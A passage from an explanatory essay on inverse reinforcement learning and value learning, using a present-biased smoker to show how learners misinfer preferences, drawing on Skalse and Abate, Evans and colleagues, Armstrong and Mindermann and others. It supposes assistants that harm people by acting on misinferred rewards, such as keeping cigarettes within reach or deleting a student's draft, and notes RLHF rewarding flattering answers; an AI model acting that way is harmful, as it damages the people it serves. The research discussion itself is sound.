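With a β of 0.5, a harm of 10 and an enjoyment of 6, the learner puts the harm at 5 and the value of a cigarette at 6 − 5 = +1, when its long-run value is 6 − 10 = −4. The difference of 5 is Gruber and Köszegi's internality, the harm that the smoker didn't weigh, and the learner leaves it out too. On their cautious figures, a β of 0.9 and a harm of $30.45 a pack, the learner would put the harm at about $27.40, which is a modest error. But the learned value has the wrong sign when the enjoyment is greater than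 βh and less than h.

With only 30 days to go on, the learner estimates the value from the odds of 26 to 4:

ln(26/4) / 2 = 1.87 / 2 = 0.94

The estimate isn't exactly 1 because a person with an 88 per cent chance of smoking each day would smoke on an average of 26.4 days in 30, and the recorded number of days has to be whole.

The learner infers a harm of about 5 only if it already knows that the enjoyment is 6. Otherwise the recorded behaviour determines only the difference between them, and an enjoyment of 51 with a harm of 50 would fit equally well. Making the learner uncertain about α does not help, because the inferred net value is positive for every α above zero.

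A learner that also estimates the person's discount factor could correctly keep the harm at 10 and infer that the person discounts it by half over the delay between the cigarette and the illness. But for an exponential discounter, the relative weight of two outcomes a fixed time apart is the same however far off they both are. The learner would therefore still conclude that the person, looking ahead from the evening before, wants tomorrow's cigarette. Becker and Murphy's impatient addict fits this description.

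### More mornings, more confidence

Statistical error shrinks with more data. If the same person carries on smoking with a probability of 88 per cent, the estimate develops like this (the last column holds the usual 95 per cent interval):

| Days observed | Days smoked | Estimated value of smoking | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 26 | 0.94 | 0.41 to 1.46 |
| 300 | 264 | 1.00 | 0.82 to 1.17 |
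| 3,000 | 2,642 | 1.00 | 0.94 to 1.05 |

After eight years of mornings, the learner is nearly certain of +1. The interval measures only chance error in the estimate, but the error here comes from the choice rule, which observing more mornings does not test.

The noise-based learner can treat smoking by someone who wants to abstain as a mistake. Under the Boltzmann rule, though, a person never chooses the worse of two options with probability above one half. The hypothesis "wants to abstain but errs" therefore fits best with α at 0, where the person chooses at random each morning. This gives the exact sequence of 30 choices a probability of about 1 in 1.07 billion. The best-fitting version of "wants to smoke", in which the person smokes with probability 26/30, gives it a probability of about 1 in 131,000. The observed choices are thus about 8,200 times more likely under "wants to smoke".

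A prior that favoured the first hypothesis by more than 8,200 to one would rescue it, but that would be a strange prior for a person we know nothing about. More data would overwhelm even that prior, since after 300 days with 264 cigarettes the ratio against the first hypothesis is about 10⁴².

The Boltzmann rule treats errors as random slips, which are most common when the options are close in value and can go in either direction. Present bias makes a person err in the same direction nearly every morning, so a learner using this rule infers a preference. Evans and colleagues found the same thing with an imaginary diner who chose doughnuts twice and a vegetarian café once. A model without present bias inferred that the diner preferred doughnuts and could explain the café visit only as noise.

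### Predictions that come out right

Engineers normally check a learned reward by testing whether it predicts behaviour in new situations, and here it does. Suppose cigarettes go up in price by an amount the smoker feels at once as a loss of 1. The real person now values smoking in the morning at 6 − 1 − 5 = 0 and smokes half the time. The learner, which puts the harm at 5, predicts the same. Suppose instead that a new filter halves the harm. The real person gives the remaining harm of 5 half weight and values smoking at 6 − 2.5 = 3.5. The learner halves its own estimate of 5 and gets the same value.

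The learned harm is β times the real one, so the learner's prediction stays correct after any proportional change to the harm, or any change to the pleasure or the price, provided that the person chooses with the cigarette in front of them. The mistake shows up only in choices made at some other time. When asked to commit the evening before, the person chooses to smoke about 2 per cent of the time, while the learner predicts 88 per cent.

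The learner therefore fails in the way Evans and colleagues warned about, predicting the smoking well but missing what the smoker values. For this reason, Skalse and Abate separate using IRL to imitate someone from using it to find out what they want. A mismatch between the learned reward and what the person wants doesn't matter for imitation, but it defeats the purpose of finding out their preferences.

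Rawat and Rust show more bluntly that a reward's fit to a person's behaviour proves little. They define the reward for each action as the logarithm of the fraction of the time the person chose it. For the smoker, with α at 1, that gives −0.14 for smoking and −2.01 for abstaining. A reward defined this way reproduces any record of choices perfectly, because it is only the record in another form.

Model selection can make the problem worse. Suppose an engineer uses the data to choose between the plain Boltzmann learner and one with β as an extra parameter. Both fit morning choices equally well. The Bayesian information criterion, a common rule for comparing models, divides a model's likelihood by the square root of the number of observations for every extra parameter. After 30 days it favours the learner without present bias by a factor of about 5.5, and after 300 days by about 17. A full Bayesian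 comparison need not penalise a parameter so heavily when the data don't constrain it, but it would not favour present bias either.

Adding evening choices to the record doesn't help if the learner still assigns smoking a single value. Suppose the record also includes 30 binding evening choices, one for smoking and 29 for abstaining. Smoking now accounts for 27 of the 60 choices, so the learner estimates its value at −0.10, as if the person were almost indifferent. It then predicts a 45 per cent chance of smoking at any hour, which is badly wrong in both the morning and the evening.

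### Adding craving, or a stock of past smoking

A natural fix is to let the reward depend on the person's condition. The most extreme smoker from the discussion of cues never prefers to smoke but enters the cue-triggered mode on 26 of the 30 days. Suppose the record marks the days with a cue, and the learner estimates a separate value of smoking for those days.

On days with a cue the person smoked 26 times out of 26, though their preferences played no part on any of those mornings. If smoking were worth 1 more than abstaining, the Boltzmann rule would give this run a probability of about 4 per cent. The probability is 62 per cent at a value of 2 and 94 per cent at a value of 3. The likelihood keeps increasing as the value rises, so only the prior stops the learner from inferring an enormous desire to smoke.

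The underlying problem is that the learner treats every recorded action as a choice. Whether smoking in a cue-triggered mode should count as a choice depends on what happens in the person before they light up, but the record contains only what they did afterwards.

Adding a consumption stock, as in Becker and Murphy's model, lets the learner account for how smoking today affects tomorrow. O'Donoghue and Rabin's naive addict is a good test case. This addict loses 2 in each period of use and keeps putting off quitting, which would bring a single loss of 12.

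Suppose a learner assumes a δ of 0.9 and no present bias. Using the drug for ever gives a discounted loss of 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20, and quitting gives a loss of 12, so a consistent planner would quit at once. The learner can fit the record of continued use by raising the loss from withdrawal from 12 to at least 20, or by cutting the loss from each period of use from 2 to 1.2 or less. Allowing for noise in the person's choices makes these thresholds less sharp, but the estimates still shift in the same direction. The learner therefore infers either that quitting is extremely painful or that the drug does little harm, and a rational-addiction theorist could give either explanation. The extra state makes the model of the habit more realistic, but the learner still concludes that continued use is the person's best option.

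### What an assistant would do with the learned reward

Suppose now that somebody builds a household assistant to maximise the reward that the learner found, and that it can do one of three things for the next 30 days. The totals use 0.94 for each cigarette by the learned reward and −4 by the person's long-run value:

| Action | Cigarettes | Total by the learned reward | Total by the long-run value |
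|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a full packet within reach every morning | 30 | 28 | −120 |
| Do nothing | 26 | 24 | −104 |
| Lock the cigarettes away | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The assistant would choose the first, which is the worst of the three by the person's long-run value. It would also turn down a stop-smoking course. A course that cost 3 and prevented every cigarette for the month would be a loss of 27 under the learned reward but a gain of 101 in the person's long-run value.

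Even if the person had acquired the habit happily, the first action would be odd, because its whole benefit comes from removing the four days without cigarettes. If randomness is treated as error, those days were slips, and a helpful assistant prevents slips. But if they were attempts to quit, the assistant has undone all of them. Economists would read them as mornings when the person had private reasons to abstain, and an assistant using that reading would leave them alone. Kang proved that no record of choices can tell the two readings apart, so whether the assistant interferes with the four days depends on an untestable interpretation, though the lock does badly on either reading.

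Some caution about the reward function seems to help. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, observe that when several reward functions fit the evidence, most existing methods pick one arbitrarily and treat it as true. They propose keeping all the candidates and choosing the action whose worst-case loss is smallest. Suppose the candidates are the learned +0.94 and the long-run −4. In the worst case, keeping the packet full would leave the person 120 worse off than the best action, doing nothing would leave them 104 worse off, and the lock 28, so the cautious assistant would choose the lock.

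That result depends on −4 being among the candidates. Under the Boltzmann rule with an α of 2 it isn't, because every reward function that fits the record values smoking at 0.94 more than abstaining. The cautious assistant would then compare a set of rewards that all favour smoking, and keep the packet full. Caution about which reward is right offers no protection when the learner has already settled on the wrong choice rule. (Whether a program should be locking away anyone's cigarettes is a separate matter, and the −4 is itself open to dispute.)

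### A learner that looks for agency

Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in AI alignment, has proposed a different way to work out what someone is after, in posts on the Alignment Forum. It doesn't assume that the best action is the likeliest. It asks how unusually well the person's behaviour serves a given utility function U, compared with behaviour picked at random:

score of U = −log₂ (probability that random behaviour does at least as well by U)

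A score of 10 bits means that only about one random pattern of behaviour in a thousand would do as well. The learner attributes to the person a utility function that their behaviour serves unusually well, after a penalty for the function's complexity. In Kosoy's proposal, "random behaviour" means a policy, or rule for acting in every situation, drawn from a prior over policies.

A cruder version is enough to show what happens with the 30-day record. It treats all 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) possible sequences of 30 choices as equally likely. Of these, 31,931 include 26 or more days of smoking, so the probability that random behaviour produces at least as much smoking as this person's is about 0.00003, and "smoke" scores 15 bits. All but 4,526 of the sequences include at least four days of abstinence, so nearly any random sequence satisfies "abstain" at least as well as the person did, and "abstain"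 scores about six millionths of a bit.

A utility function that rewards smoking on exactly those 26 days, and abstaining on the other four, would score 30 bits before the deduction for complexity, since only one sequence matches it. Specifying which four of the 30 days are the exceptions takes 14.7 bits, and specifying that there are four takes up to 5 more. Deducting these leaves about 10 bits, so plain "smoke" scores higher.

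Kosoy has in mind a prior that favours simple policies, not a uniform draw, and such a prior would make "smoke every day" fairly probable. If that policy had a probability of 5 per cent, with the rest spread evenly as before, "smoke" would score only 4.3 bits, but this would still be higher than the 0.07 bits for "abstain".

A different baseline can remove the ranking. If random behaviour includes smoking on 87 per cent of days, "smoke" scores 0.67 bits and "abstain" 0.78, and the record is no evidence of either goal. This is arguably the right answer for an addict, but to get it somebody has to choose a baseline in which this person smokes when they aren't pursuing anything, which is what the learner was supposed to find out. So an agency-based learner avoids the Boltzmann rule but still attributes a wish to smoke to this person, unless the habit is already built into the baseline.

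### How much error a choice rule can bear

Beyond the example of the smoker, a designer would like to know which mistakes about human choice are harmless. Skalse and Abate give an exact answer for the standard choice rules. They suppose that the learner assumes one rule, the person follows another, and the learner has unlimited data. They then check whether the learned reward meets one of two standards. The weaker standard requires it to have the same best policies as the person's true reward, and the stronger requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

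By the weaker standard, a learner using the Boltzmann rule can tolerate many kinds of error. It gets the best policies right whenever the person has some chance of taking every action and is most likely to take the best one. The size and pattern of the errors don't otherwise matter. The smoker doesn't meet this condition, because their most likely action in the morning is to smoke, and the best action by long-run value is to abstain.

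For a smoker with a milder bias, with a β of 0.7, smoking looks worth 6 − 7 = −1 in the morning, and the person smokes on about 12 per cent of days. The learner infers a value of −1 when the long-run value is −4, but the sign is right, so an assistant that used the learned reward would favour abstinence. Noise-based learners therefore do fairly well with people who give in now and then, but go wrong with people who usually give in, including most of those we'd call addicted.

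The theorem specifies exactly what must be true for the learner to be right, but it doesn't establish that −4 is the true reward. On Becker and Murphy's view, the smoker values the morning's +1, so the smoker passes the test and nothing has gone wrong.

Under the stronger standard, the Boltzmann rule tolerates only a wrong value of α. The milder smoker shows why. The learned reward counts a cigarette as a loss of 1, so a treat worth 2 outweighs it, but in long-run value the person still ends up 2 worse off. Maximum causal entropy likewise tolerates only a wrong weight on randomness, and the assumption of perfectly optimal choice tolerates no mistakes.

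Skalse and Abate also show that under all the standard rules, a wrong discount factor can lead the learner to the wrong best policies. In the 2022 paper they supposed that a nearly correct discount factor would at least give a similar result. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that it need not. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where the two rank every policy alike, to 1. However small the error in the discount factor, there are cases in which the learned reward ends up at a distance of at least 0.5 from the true one. They call such rewards nearly orthogonal. (On their definition 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, and a right angle would be 0.71, but it is a large distance all the same.)

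Some rewards cancel out at one discount factor but not at another. A reward function might add 100 when a person smokes and subtract about 111.1 the next day. If the person's discount factor δ is 0.9 a day, the later loss is worth exactly 100 today, so the two terms never affect what the person does. A learner that assumes a δ of 0.9 therefore can't tell whether they are there. If the person's δ is 0.91, the two terms add up to a net loss of about 1.1 for each cigarette. Making both terms a thousand times larger raises the net loss to about 1,100, which would outweigh every other reason that person had for smoking.

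The theorem concerns the worst case, which needs huge rewards that almost cancel. Skalse and Abate allow that limiting the learner to a narrower set of reward functions might rule such cases out, though the set would have to contain the true one. With a reward as plain as "enjoyment now, harm later", a small mistake in the discount factor makes a small mistake in the harm. A learner that assumed a δ of 1 for someone who discounted the harm by 1 per cent would infer a harm of 9.9 instead of 10. The learner fails in the smoker's case because it misses half of the harm, which is a large error to begin with. The theorem covers rules with exponential discounting, and Skalse and Abate leave open whether hyperbolic discounting leads to a similar result.

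They prove the same kind of result for mistakes about the consequences of actions, such as those of smokers who misjudge the risk. A smoker with no present bias who believed that the harm was 5, when it is 10, would make the same choices in the morning as the present-biased smoker. A learner that assumed this smoker knew the facts would again put the harm at 5.

Another theorem in the 2024 paper is about people who behave almost exactly as the choice rule requires. Under the Boltzmann rule, or any other rule in which behaviour changes smoothly with reward, two very different reward functions can produce nearly the same behaviour. For example, with an α of 2, someone who values smoking at 0.01 more than abstaining smokes on 50.5 per cent of mornings, and someone with the opposite preference, who values it at 0.01 less, smokes on 49.5 per cent. It would take roughly 38,000 mornings, or a little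 over a century, to reliably distinguish either of them from someone who decides by tossing a coin. This limits what a learner can find out, but it matters less for addiction, since a person who smokes on 26 days in 30 is far from indifferent in the morning.

Skalse and Abate conclude that people should be cautious about using IRL to find out what someone wants, and suggest combining it with other sources of data. The smoker example gives a simpler reason for this advice than the theorems do, which is that observing only the smoker's mornings doesn't provide enough information to tell what the smoker wants.

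### The same rule in preference training

Developers of language models rely on the Boltzmann rule too. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers at a time, and a program fits a reward function to their choices. Lazzati and Metelli list the usual model for such comparisons, the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, which is the Boltzmann rule for two options with an α of 1.

An answer that people pick over its rival 88 per cent of the time gets a reward about 2 points higher. The calculation is the same even if they pick it because it flatters them and would think less of it the next day.

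## Learning the bias together with the preference

The noise-based learner misjudged the smoker's preferences because its choice rule left out present bias. The obvious fix is to add the bias to the choice rule and have the learner estimate its strength along with the person's preferences. Evans and colleagues built such a learner for their example of a regretful smoker, but they tested it on people choosing where to eat.

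### A person as a short program

They describe a person as a program made of two functions that call each other. The first takes the person's situation s and a delay d, and returns the probability of each action a by the Boltzmann rule. The second works out the expected utility (EU) of an action, which the first needs:

chance of a ∝ exp(α × EU(s, a, d))

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + average of EU(s′, a′, d + 1)

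U(s, a) is the utility of the action itself, s′ is the situation that follows and a′ is the next action. The delay d is the number of steps until the action, and k sets how steeply the person discounts, as in Mazur's hyperbolic curve. Valuing an action requires predicting what the person will do next, so the second function calls the first. The calls continue until the person's walk ends.

Naive and sophisticated people differ only in the delay that the program uses for this prediction. For a naive person it uses d + 1, because they expect to weigh the next step's result when they reach it as they do now. For a sophisticated person it uses 0, because they know the result will be immediate when they take that step. The program also sets d to 0 when it computes what either person actually does, so only the sophisticated person predicts their own choices correctly.

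Evans and colleagues wrote the program in WebPPL, a language that can infer the settings of such a program from a person's actions. The five settings are the utilities, α, k, the person's type (naive, sophisticated or without any discounting), and their beliefs about the world, such as whether a restaurant is open. The learner starts with a uniform prior over a limited range of each setting and tries every combination on a grid. It ends with a probability for each combination, so its estimate of the café's value to this person can, for example, be higher if they discount steeply.

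### Doughnuts and the vegetarian café

The setting is a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut chain. Each restaurant gives one utility on arrival and another one time step later, so a tempting restaurant can be disappointing afterwards.

Alice takes the shortest route to the café but turns off on the way and eats at the second doughnut shop. Someone who wanted doughnuts all along would have gone to the first doughnut shop, which was closer to where Alice started. Beth reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the second doughnut shop.

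Some made-up utilities show how the program produces both routes. Suppose a doughnut gives 6 on arrival and −4 a step later, the café gives 0 on arrival and 10 a step later, and k is 1. From the starting point, the options look like this:

| Option | Calculation | Value from the start |
|---|---|---|
| First doughnut shop, 2 steps away | 6/3 − 4/4 | 1.00 |
| Second doughnut shop, 3 steps away | 6/4 − 4/5 | 0.70 |
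| Café by the short route, 5 steps | 10/7 | 1.43 |
| Café by the long route, 7 steps | 10/9 | 1.11 |

A naive person sets off for the café by the short route. Three steps later she is at the second doughnut shop, where a doughnut is worth 6 − 4/2 = 4 to her and the café, two steps further on, is worth 10/4 = 2.5, so she goes in. A sophisticated person foresees that she would go in, which makes the short route worth only 0.70 to her, so she takes the long one.

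Alice's route implies that the café's later utility is between 7 and 16, compared with a total of 2 for a doughnut. Below 7, she would have gone straight to the first doughnut shop, and above 16, she would have walked past the second. Evans and colleagues' learner similarly inferred that the café is better for Alice, but not by very much. It did not rule out that she chooses almost at random.

If the noodle shop on Beth's way is closed, another possible explanation for her route is that she wanted noodles, found the shop shut and settled for the café. The learner infers a strong liking for noodles if it assumes she thought the shop was open. If she knew it was closed, her route is no evidence of whether she likes noodles.

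The learner can find Alice's bias because her first few steps are a choice made at a distance, like the smoker's binding choice the evening before. A learner that gave smoking a single value did poorly on the earlier record of 30 mornings with 26 cigarettes and 30 binding evening choices with one cigarette. A learner with β in its choice rule does much better if it knows that α is 2 and the enjoyment is 6. It estimates from the mornings that β × harm is 5.06. It then estimates from the evenings that β is 0.56, which makes the harm about 9 and the long-run value of a cigarette about −3. The true values were 0.5 for β, 10 for the harm and −4 for the long-run value.

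In the last example, a diner eats doughnuts twice and goes to the café once, by Beth's long route. A model without present bias inferred that the diner prefers doughnuts, but Evans and colleagues' learner gives a probability of 0.59 ± 0.05 that the diner prefers the café.

This is a small shift. If the prior treated the restaurants alike, the three meals moved the odds from about even to about 1.4 to 1. The shift would be larger if the prior gave less probability to very random choice. The example shows that a learner can infer a preference for the less frequent choice, but here it did so only with weak confidence and from data that favoured that inference.

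### What human judges made of the same routes

In three studies, Evans and colleagues compared the learner's inferences with those of people who saw the same maps, because there were no real diners whose preferences they could check.

In the first study, 120 people saw either Alice's route or Beth's. They knew that the diner had accurate information, and they had seen two earlier trips that suggested she liked the café. They rated four explanations from 1 to 3. For Alice, they gave the highest rating to the explanation that the doughnuts had tempted her, ahead of a wish for variety, a preference for doughnuts, and the café being too far. For Beth, they rated avoiding temptation highest. Participants already had good evidence of the diner's preference, so the study tested how they explained a lapse, which is easier than inferring the preference.

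In the second study, participants saw no earlier trips and wrote their own explanations, 31 for Alice and 40 for Beth. Evans and colleagues sorted the answers into categories that matched settings in the program. The participants and the learner agreed on the three leading explanations for each route, but both rated false beliefs and plain preferences above time inconsistency. The learner did so because a lapse like Alice's requires utilities within a narrow range, such as the 7 to 16 in the example.

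The third study used the three meals. Of 50 people, 27 (54 per cent) judged that the diner preferred the café. Evans and colleagues give a 95 per cent interval of plus or minus 7 points, which includes an even split. That interval is probably too narrow. If each person gave one answer, 7 points is a single standard error, and the 95 per cent interval would run from about 40 to 68 per cent. The study therefore gives little support to the learner's 0.59, though it counts against the idea that people take whatever someone chooses most to be what that person prefers.

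The names of the restaurants may also have influenced people's judgements, since doughnuts are a stock example of temptation and vegetarian cafés of virtue. Neutral names would have shown how much of the judgement came from the routes.

A more basic limitation for addiction is that one meal on the grid has no effect on the next. The diners have no consumption stock, no withdrawal and no cue-triggered mode. Agreement with onlookers is also a doubtful standard for inferences about an addict's preferences, since onlookers disagree about what addicts want. Evans and colleagues list more realistic settings and a better standard than human judgement as the priorities for further work.

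### When a known bias helps

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people because real people's wants are unknown. They gave each simulated person a reward function and a bias, generated behaviour, and checked how much probability a Bayesian learner assigned to the true reward. They altered parts of the standard formula for the value of an action to produce random error, optimism, an illusion of control, loss aversion, attention only to peak experiences, two kinds of short-sightedness, and hyperbolic discounting.

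The first experiments used 20 randomly generated worlds, each with 10 states, 2 actions and 64 candidate reward functions. The learner received 3, 15 or 30 of the person's moves. When it had a correct model of the person's bias, it usually learned more from a biased person than from a perfect planner. With 30 moves and each bias's strength at its best setting, this held for every bias except loss aversion.

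A driving simulation shows why. The learner had four candidate rewards, which differed in how much the driver cared about speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whatever the reward, so the learner typically gave the true reward a probability of 25 per cent, the same as a guess. A driver who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and otherwise merged. The learner typically gave this driver's true reward a probability of 50 per cent.

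The same thing can happen with cigarettes. Suppose the enjoyment is 6, people choose without error, and the learner wants to know whether the harm is 8 or 14. A time-consistent person abstains in both cases. A person with a β of 0.5 smokes if the harm is 8 and abstains if it is 14, so a learner that knew β could tell the two harms apart. If the learner instead wanted to know whether the harm is 4 or 8, the present-biased person would smoke in both cases, and only the time-consistent person's choice would reveal the answer. A bias helps the learner only when it makes behaviour differ between the rewards the learner is considering.

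Chan and colleagues also tested a learner that assumed the Boltzmann rule when the person had one of the other biases. It often did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. Assuming the wrong bias made much more difference to how well the learner did than which bias the person had when the learner knew it.

A learner that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength frequently beat the Boltzmann learner, as did one that confused the two kinds of short-sightedness. For the smoker with a β of 0.5 and a harm of 10, a learner that assumed a β of 0.7 would put the harm at 5/0.7, or 7.1, and correctly conclude that cigarettes are bad for this person. A learner that assumed 0.9, Gruber and Köszegi's cautious figure, would put the harm at 5.6 and conclude that they are good. So a roughly correct estimate of the bias is useful, but for a serious addict it has to be close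 enough for the learner to recognise that the drug is bad for them.

All these results come from simulations in which the experimenters chose the bias. The experimenters didn't separate naive people from sophisticated ones, and they point out that benefiting from a bias requires a precise model of it.

### Learning the bias from data

A learner that assumes the wrong bias in advance can infer the wrong preferences. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but a learner that assumed hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night. An assistant acting on that conclusion might delete the draft so that the student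 could write through the night again.

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the choice rule itself, using a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and outputs behaviour. Training can adjust the network until it plans as the person does, then hold the network fixed and adjust the reward until the output matches the person's behaviour. They had to assume that the person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also had to assume either that the learner knows what the person wanted in some of the tasks, or that the person plans almost perfectly, so that training can start from a network that plans well.

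They simulated 12 kinds of people on maps of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried rewards, with 8,000 examples of behaviour. Five of the kinds had a bias, one was perfect, and the other six were the same people with Boltzmann noise added. The scores below show how much of the maximum reward a planner would earn for the person by following the learned reward:

| Person | Assume perfect choice | Assume Boltzmann | Learn rule, some rewards known | Learn rule, person near-perfect | Exact planner, perfect choice assumed |
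|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 86% | 74% | 91% | 88% | 96% |
| Sophisticated | 88% | 77% | 92% | 88% | 97% |
| Naive, noisy | 53% | 77% | 99% | 76% | 48% |
| Sophisticated, noisy | 52% | 75% | 99% | 77% | 48% |
| All 12 kinds | 67% | 80% | 90% | 86% | 72% |

The first four columns of scores use the neural network, which only approximates good planning, and the last uses an exact planner. Shah and colleagues conclude that learning the bias helps, but that the loss from using a network outweighs the gain. This holds for people who choose without noise. For noisy discounters, the exact planner did worst, and learning with some known rewards was nearly perfect. A fairer comparison would have included an exact planner that allowed for noise.

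A learner that assumed perfect choice could easily infer the preferences of the noiseless discounters. Shah and colleagues suggest that if someone eventually reaches the best square, a learner can identify that square without understanding the detours. A learner can't rely on this with addiction, because temptation leads the smoker to the habit itself, and they may never reach the better outcome.

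The assumptions also fit an addict badly. A person who does what is bad for them on 26 days in 30 isn't close to perfect. Using known rewards instead would mean finding decisions where we are sure what the smoker wants, measuring the bias there and applying it to cigarettes. The bias may not carry over, since people don't discount every kind of reward equally steeply. Shah and colleagues call the assumption of a common planner very strong, for much the same reason. They couldn't drop the starting point either. When they trained the network and the rewards together from scratch, acting on the learned rewards earned about 3 per cent of the maximum.

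Better planners for people who don't discount exponentially have appeared since. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, give a method for planning with any discount curve that never gives later rewards more weight than earlier ones. In one example, a planner chooses between an even chance of 40 after two moves and an even chance of 70 after four. The later gamble is worth more under exponential discounting at 0.8 a move (17.9 against 16), but the earlier one is worth more under hyperbolic discounting with k = 1 (10 against 8.75).

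Their planner carries out the plan that was best at the start, so it models a smoker who never breaks a resolution. A learner for addicts needs a planner that makes a plan and then departs from it as an addicted smoker would. The method also computes behaviour from a known reward and a known discount curve, so it supplies one component of a learner but doesn't itself infer what anyone wants.

### Four accounts of one smoker

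Even with a perfect planner and unlimited data, one difficulty would remain that no estimate of β removes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat behaviour as the result of applying a choice rule to a reward function, where the learner sees only the behaviour. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some choice rule would produce that behaviour given that reward function, because a rule can ignore the reward and always produce that behaviour.

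When there are too many possible explanations, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and they find, surprisingly, that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help.

Take a tidier version of the present-biased smoker, who always smokes when deciding in the morning and always chooses to abstain when making a binding choice the evening before. Most people would describe this person as in the first row of the table. Three other accounts produce exactly the same behaviour:

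| Account | How the person chooses | What the person wants |
|---|---|---|
| Present bias | Gives later harm half weight | A cigarette is worth −4 |
| Perfect choice | Always takes the best action | To smoke when deciding in the morning, and to abstain when deciding the evening before |
| No wants | Follows a fixed routine | Nothing, since every outcome is worth 0 |
| Reversal | Gives later effects half weight, then takes whatever looks worst | A cigarette is worth +4 |

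The last account sounds absurd, but it fits the behaviour. It assumes that a cigarette is unpleasant by 6 and does 10 of good later, and that the person chooses whichever option looks worse. In the morning, smoking looks worth −6 + 5 = −1, which is worse than abstaining, so the person smokes. The evening before, it looks worth 0.5 × (−6 + 10) = +2, which is better than abstaining, so the person chooses to abstain. An assistant that believed this account would conclude that smoking is good for the person, so it would remove the lock and keep the packet full.

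An account that reproduces the behaviour cannot be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour alone, because it must contain the same information. Suppose that description takes 1,000 bits. The perfect-choice account adds only the instruction "whatever this person does is what they want", perhaps 50 bits, so it is close to the shortest possible account. The reversed account is the present-bias account with two minus signs added, so the two are almost the same length. Armstrong and Mindermann prove both points, provided that the programming language can express such simple operations briefly.

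They also conjecture, with arguments but no proof, that the account most people would accept is longer than the degenerate ones. A sensible account has to record how much each bias distorts each decision, and people's judgements about that depend on many details that the behaviour doesn't settle. The conjecture may fail for someone as simple as this smoker, whose three numbers and one formula might also be the shortest description of the behaviour. But even then, the perfect-choice account could use the same formula and add its short instruction, which would make it only slightly longer. Such a small difference in length gives the learner little reason to prefer one account over the other, and no reason to choose between −4 and +4.

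Observing the smoker in more situations doesn't help, because the argument already assumes that the learner knows what the person would do in every situation. Using other measures of simplicity that also count a program's running time doesn't help either.

An assistant that doesn't know a person's reward function can serve them very badly. According to a theorem that Armstrong and Mindermann borrow from Tom Everitt and colleagues, some reward function makes the assistant's loss at least half of the worst possible, whatever the assistant does. For the smoker, suppose the only candidate rewards are −4 and +4 per cigarette. Over 30 days, locking the packet away loses 120 if the true reward is +4, and keeping it full loses 120 if the true reward is −4. The assistant's safest choice is to allow a cigarette on half the days, which loses 60 either way.

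This argument is a more serious problem for value learning than for physics, though someone could object that it counts equally against both. A physicist also splits what happens into two parts, laws and starting conditions, and could just as easily write a "law" that lists everything that ever happens and needs no starting conditions. Nobody gives up on physics for this reason. Physicists can usually ignore such rival accounts because they all agree on what will be observed. A value learner can't, because the rival accounts of the smoker imply that an assistant should do opposite things.

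### What could be added to the behaviour

People often agree when they judge each other's wants and weaknesses. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. They call these normative assumptions, and hope that a small set of them would let a learner work out the rest from data.

One candidate assumption is that people's regret is accurate. *Normative assumptions regret*, a post on the Alignment Forum, explains how this could help. If the learner takes stated regret as correct and the person's actions consistently match what they say they want, an account in which the person acts against their own wants needs extra complications to explain the match, so a preference for simpler accounts starts to count against it. For the smoker, this assumption rules out the reversed account, because each cigarette can't be worth +4 to someone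 who regrets smoking. It also counts against the account in which the smoker chooses perfectly.

However, the assumption needs qualifying. A smoker may express regret because a doctor is in the room, or may regret the cost and not the smoking. The post concedes that whether to believe a particular expression of regret depends on the context in complicated ways, and a long list of exceptions removes the simplicity that made the assumption useful. It also warns against building a program that only minimises regret, since the program could presumably do so by leaving someone without anything to regret. Its sequel, *Normative assumptions*, considers asking people about their values more generally, which has the same problem because people lie, mislead and misjudge themselves.

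Assumptions can also come from psychology, as some already do in Evans and colleagues' learner. It allows only α above zero and only three kinds of discounter, which excludes the reversed account before it observes any behaviour. This exclusion is sensible, but the choice among the remaining accounts can still depend on the prior. If a learner assigns equal prior probability to a β of 1 with a harm of 5 and a β of 0.5 with a harm of 10, a record of mornings leaves those probabilities unchanged. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that judgements about bias vary. American and Indian participants in a 1984 study explained the same actions differently, and Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about which answer to a well-known decision puzzle was rational, and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. Economists also disagree about whether the smoker is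 biased at all.

By using several tasks, Shah and colleagues also assume that a person follows the same choice rule in all of them. They note that this isn't enough by itself, because someone who maximises a reward and someone who minimises its opposite behave identically in every task. The learner still needs known rewards or near-perfect choice to tell the two apart.

A learner might also look at how the person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob and having to call or fold. She might want to win the money, or to flatter Bob by letting him win. Her cards are very strong, but Bob is playing very confidently. If she wants the money and judges by her cards, she calls, expecting to win. If she wants Bob to win and judges by his confidence, she also calls, expecting to lose. An observer who could read the steps of her reasoning would know which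 outcome she wanted. For a smoker, evidence about wanting and liking in the brain might help in a similar way, though someone would first have to establish what each signal means.

A more radical response denies that there is a reward function to find. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) disputes that people approximately maximise expected utility, and emphasises that people construct their preferences and hold values that they can't always compare. On that view, the four accounts of the smoker may describe something that doesn't exist. But an assistant would still have to decide what to do with the cigarettes.

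### When the learner can change the person

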